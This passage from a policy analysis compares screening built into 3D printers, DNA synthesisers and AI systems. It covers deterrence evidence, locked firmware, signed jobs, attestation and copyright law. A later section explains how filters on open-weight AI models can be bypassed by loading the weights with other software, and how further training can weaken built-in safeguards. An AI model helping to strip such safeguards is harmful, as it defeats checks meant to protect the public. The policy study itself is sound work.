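Removing the screening matters most on a device its owner controls, but the evidence on removal is the weakest. Printers that block the printing of guns are not yet in general use, and nobody appears to have counted how many people run an AI model without its filter.

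A better detector helps with altered copies and new items because both still pass through it. Columbia University's shape signature recognised nearly all the disguised gun parts that an exact hash missed, and DNA companies patched their tools after the Paraphrase Project. But no detector can stop an item that never reaches it. Let q be the share of forbidden items that go through a working check, and s the share of those that the check catches. The share it stops is

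q · s

If only 20% of forbidden items go through the check, raising the detection rate s from 90% to 99.9% increases the share stopped from 18% to just under 20%. A better detector cannot raise that share above 20%.

Better detection helps only partly when someone splits a task into pieces. Developers can teach a tool to recognise smaller pieces, but below some size a piece is too ordinary to judge by itself, and someone has to connect it to the others. A DNA company can compare one customer's orders over several months, but it does not know what the customer bought from a competitor. EFF considers splitting a gun file trivially easy, though no published test shows how often detectors would miss the pieces.

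### Printers that descend from open designs

Weinberg argues against gun-blocking printers partly on the grounds that all desktop 3D printers descend from open-source designs and that their owners expect to modify them. One early design was RepRap, which the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) describes as a self-replicating printer with an open-source licence. People can still build a printer from open parts in dozens of ways.

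Because most printers run open-source software, Weinberg expects many popular packages to leave out the check by default. A person who installed one to get better prints would then remove the check without meaning to.

Bambu Lab, Creality, Elegoo and Anycubic together shipped 88% of entry-level 3D printers in one quarter of 2026, according to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge*. Weinberg's contrast between 3D printers and paper printers, which come from a few companies, therefore fits the early hobby better than today's market. Regulators could reach most new 3D printers through a few companies, much as the central banks reached the makers of colour copiers.

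Some of these printers are also less open than earlier models. Geerling (2026), in *Bambu Lab is abusing the open source social contract*, complains that Bambu Lab's default setup sends every print through the company's servers. Geerling took the printer off the internet, stopped updating it and switched to an independent slicer, but admits that this is unusual. Most owners probably keep the default settings, so a check built into those settings would remain active on most new machines.

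Weinberg is still right that a determined person could avoid screening. They could build a printer or buy an old one. Lieb cites an industry estimate that there are already more than 3 million 3D printers in the world.

### Who an imperfect block deters

Supporters of gun-blocking printers can accept all this and reply that most people are not determined to evade a block. Barros Farrar notes that legislation has shaped behaviour by removing easy options. Gun-safety advocates told Lieb that printers let children and people with felony convictions get guns they cannot legally buy. A block that stopped only the beginners among them could still prevent some shootings, but it would fall well short of Everytown's aim of making it "impossible to use a 3D printer to print a gun".

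Counterfeiting offers the closest parallel. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) describes "opportunist" counterfeiters, with a median age of perhaps 18, who print a few notes at a time on ordinary home equipment. It concludes that blocks in printers and software "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but would not stop a determined hacker. This is an expert committee's judgement, not a measurement. Inkjet notes still accounted for about $29 million of the $56 million in counterfeits passed in the United States in the 2005 fiscal year. A lot of amateur counterfeiting evidently continued despite the blocks, though there might have been more without them.

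The best measurements of deterrence come from a different field, age checks on pornography websites. Twenty-five US states have passed laws since 2023 requiring these sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub responded by blocking all visitors from most of those states, while two of its largest competitors ignored the laws. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) followed the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. They compared changes in browsing in states where a block had begun with changes over the same weeks in states without one.

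For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued because people used VPNs, services that hide a user's location. About 10 moved from restricted to unrestricted sites, and 10 stopped. The restrictions ended about a fifth of the viewing on the sites that applied them, and a tenth of the total.

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found that searches for the main site that complied with age verification fell by 51% within three months, while searches for a non-complying site rose by 48.1%. Looking only at complying sites would have made age verification look much more effective. A count of refused gun prints would mislead in the same way, because it would not show how many people then used another printer.

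These percentages do not apply directly to guns. The panel contained only adults, who could watch pornography legally and had little fear of punishment for using a VPN. Printing a working gun takes more skill and patience than opening another website, so a refusal might deter a larger share of beginners. But someone who wants a gun badly enough may find one elsewhere. EFF points out that people who commit gun violence nearly always use commercially made weapons.

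Even a warning can change what people do. In Britain, Pornhub showed a warning and a chatbot to people who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse. According to IWF's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*, researchers led by the University of Tasmania found that these searches fell, and that in most sessions that triggered the warning, the user did not appear to search for this material again. This suggests that some people stop when challenged, but the evaluation measured behaviour on one website, and some of those people may have searched elsewhere.

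For children, a block that is on from the start has a clear advantage over one that parents must set up. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates parental controls as highly effective if parents enable them, partly because they can stop a child from installing a VPN. But it cites a survey in which only about 47% of parents made full use of the controls on their children's phones. A pupil using a school's 3D printer, like a child using a parent's phone, doesn't own the machine. Everytown wants schools and libraries to install blocking software on their printers. To remove it, a pupil would have to tamper with somebody else's machine, often in view of the staff.

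Nobody has yet measured whom a block on a 3D printer deters. New York's law could provide the data, since police there must report recovered printed guns and researchers could compare the trend with trends in other states. But if manufacturers sell the New York version of their printers everywhere, as EFF expects, no unaffected states will be left for comparison.

### Ways to keep a check in place

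Makers and lawmakers have several ways to make removal harder. Each takes some control away from the owner.

| Method | What the owner must accept | Repair | Privacy | Competition | Offline use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked firmware | Only the maker's software in the machine | The owner cannot fix software faults after support ends | No loss from the lock itself | Excludes independent firmware | Yes |
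| Signed jobs | Only files from an approved slicer | The printer depends on continued support for that slicer | Designs stay private only if the slicer runs locally | Excludes independent slicers | Yes, with a local slicer |
| Remote attestation | Reports on the machine's software | A modified machine may lose service | The server learns what software is running | The server's operator chooses which systems to accept | Only between reports |
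| Network approval | A connection to the checking service | The machine stops working if the service closes | The service may receive every design | Favours companies that can run a service | None, unless the maker allows exceptions |
| Law against circumvention | A legal risk when changing the machine | Repairers may need an exemption | No direct loss | Makers may use it against rivals | Yes |

Locked firmware relies on a digital signature. The maker computes a hash of the firmware m and signs it with a private key k:

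σ = Sign(k, hash(m))

Each time the machine starts, its processor uses a matching public key to check that the signature σ belongs to the installed firmware. If somebody has changed the firmware, the check fails and the machine does not start. Bambu Lab's printers use this method, called Secure Boot, according to 3D Printing Industry. Applied strictly, it would exclude open-source firmware such as Marlin and Klipper, which the maker community relies on, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*.

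A printer can apply the same test to each job and accept only files that an approved slicer has signed. This is weaker if the slicer signs files on the owner's computer, because the private key has to be there too and a skilled owner may find it. The key is safer on a server, but the owner then has to send designs to that server. EFF also warns that a manufacturer could use such a lock to restrict owners to its own brand of plastic.

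In remote attestation, a device proves to a server what software it is running. The server sends a random number, and a secure part of the device signs it together with fingerprints of the firmware, operating system and app. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old answer. The server compares the fingerprints with those of approved software and refuses service if they don't match. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* points out that without such a proof, a website that asks a device for its owner's age cannot tell whether the answer is valid.

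The effect on competition depends on who writes the list of approved operating systems. GrapheneOS, which develops an alternative to the standard Android system, explains that Android's hardware attestation can approve other operating systems. But in a thread on X reported by Android Authority, it objected that the way Google and Apple use attestation would "increasingly lock out hardware and OS competition".

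Attestation can stop a modified machine only if the machine needs something from the server. A bank can refuse to open an account page on a modified phone, but a 3D printer that already has its file and plastic can print even if it fails the test. Network approval makes the machine depend on a server by requiring permission before each job. The US policy on DNA synthesis takes this approach for new benchtop machines, with limited offline use, but not for synthesisers already sold. Owners then depend on the company that gives permission, and EFF says a 3D printer becomes "an expensive paperweight" if that company closes.

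Laws can forbid people to remove a check even when they are technically able to. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing measures that control access to copyrighted works. A check that stops a printer from making guns does not control access to a work, but the firmware that contains the check is copyrighted. The law may therefore protect a lock on the firmware, which would also protect the check.

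The government grants exemptions every three years. In 2014 the advocacy group Public Knowledge asked for one to stop printer makers from using copyright law to force owners to buy expensive branded materials (*What does 3D printing have to do with the DMCA?*). The version of the exemption that Weinberg (2018) quotes allows owners to break a lock "solely for the purpose of using alternative feedstock", which would not cover removing a gun check.

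Such laws are hard to enforce in private homes but can discourage people from distributing modified software publicly. In 2026 Bambu Lab threatened legal action against the developer of an independent slicer that used all of its printers' features without the company's cloud. The company said the program impersonated its official software, while Geerling says the developer had used Bambu Lab's open-source code unchanged. The dispute did not involve guns, but it shows how a company can pressure an identifiable developer. Tom's Hardware reported that the version of California's bill passed by the Assembly would have made it a misdemeanour for owners to disable the gun check, but the final law does not include that offence.

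### Open-weight models and AI chips

These methods tie a check to a particular machine, but anyone who has an open-weight model's files can copy them to another suitable computer and run the model with different software. The developer can sign its own app and lock the filter inside, but another program can load the same weights without the filter. Attestation does not help either, because a downloaded model needs nothing from a server. The developer could keep part of the model on a server, but that would defeat the purpose of downloading it, which is to run it independently.

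In *3D Printer Surveillance*, Schneier compares print blocking to digital locks on music and films because both try to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things. The comparison fits open-weight AI models even better, because a printer maker controls the printer's processor when the printer leaves the factory, but the developer of an open-weight model usually has no control over the computer that runs it.

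A law could forbid distributing models without safeguards, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Copyright law is also a poor tool for keeping safeguards in place. When the US Copyright Office refused an exemption for AI security research in 2024, an official explained that the matter "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Section 1201 prohibits breaking digital locks, and a person who runs a model without a separate filter has probably not broken one. Safeguards built into the weights, such as those produced by filtering training data in *Deep Ignorance*, remain in every copy, though further training can weaken them.

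Some proposals would put controls in the chips instead, and most of these would restrict who obtains or uses the hardware. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in 2025, called for exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, so officials could notice if a buyer had moved them to a forbidden country. Other proposals would have a chip stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. Like vetting the buyers of DNA synthesisers, these controls can keep equipment from some people without anyone examining what the others make with it.

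An AI chip multiplies and adds numbers, and it does the same kinds of arithmetic whether the model is writing a poem or instructions for a weapon. To judge an output, the chip would need to know which numbers represent the finished text or picture and then run a classifier on them. The problem is milder for a 3D printer's firmware, because G-code at least describes the movements that build the object.

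A manufacturer could instead make a chip that ran only approved programs with a filter built in. Because this would lock the firmware of a general-purpose processor, the maker would also have to approve games, film editing and scientific software, or find a reliable way to distinguish them from AI models. Every owner would face harder repairs and less competition among suppliers, and the chips already in people's computers would remain unlocked.

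Restricting hardware is more practical for large systems, which need many advanced chips from few suppliers. It could limit who trains or hosts the most capable models. It would do much less about image generators at home, because they can run on gaming computers that people already own.
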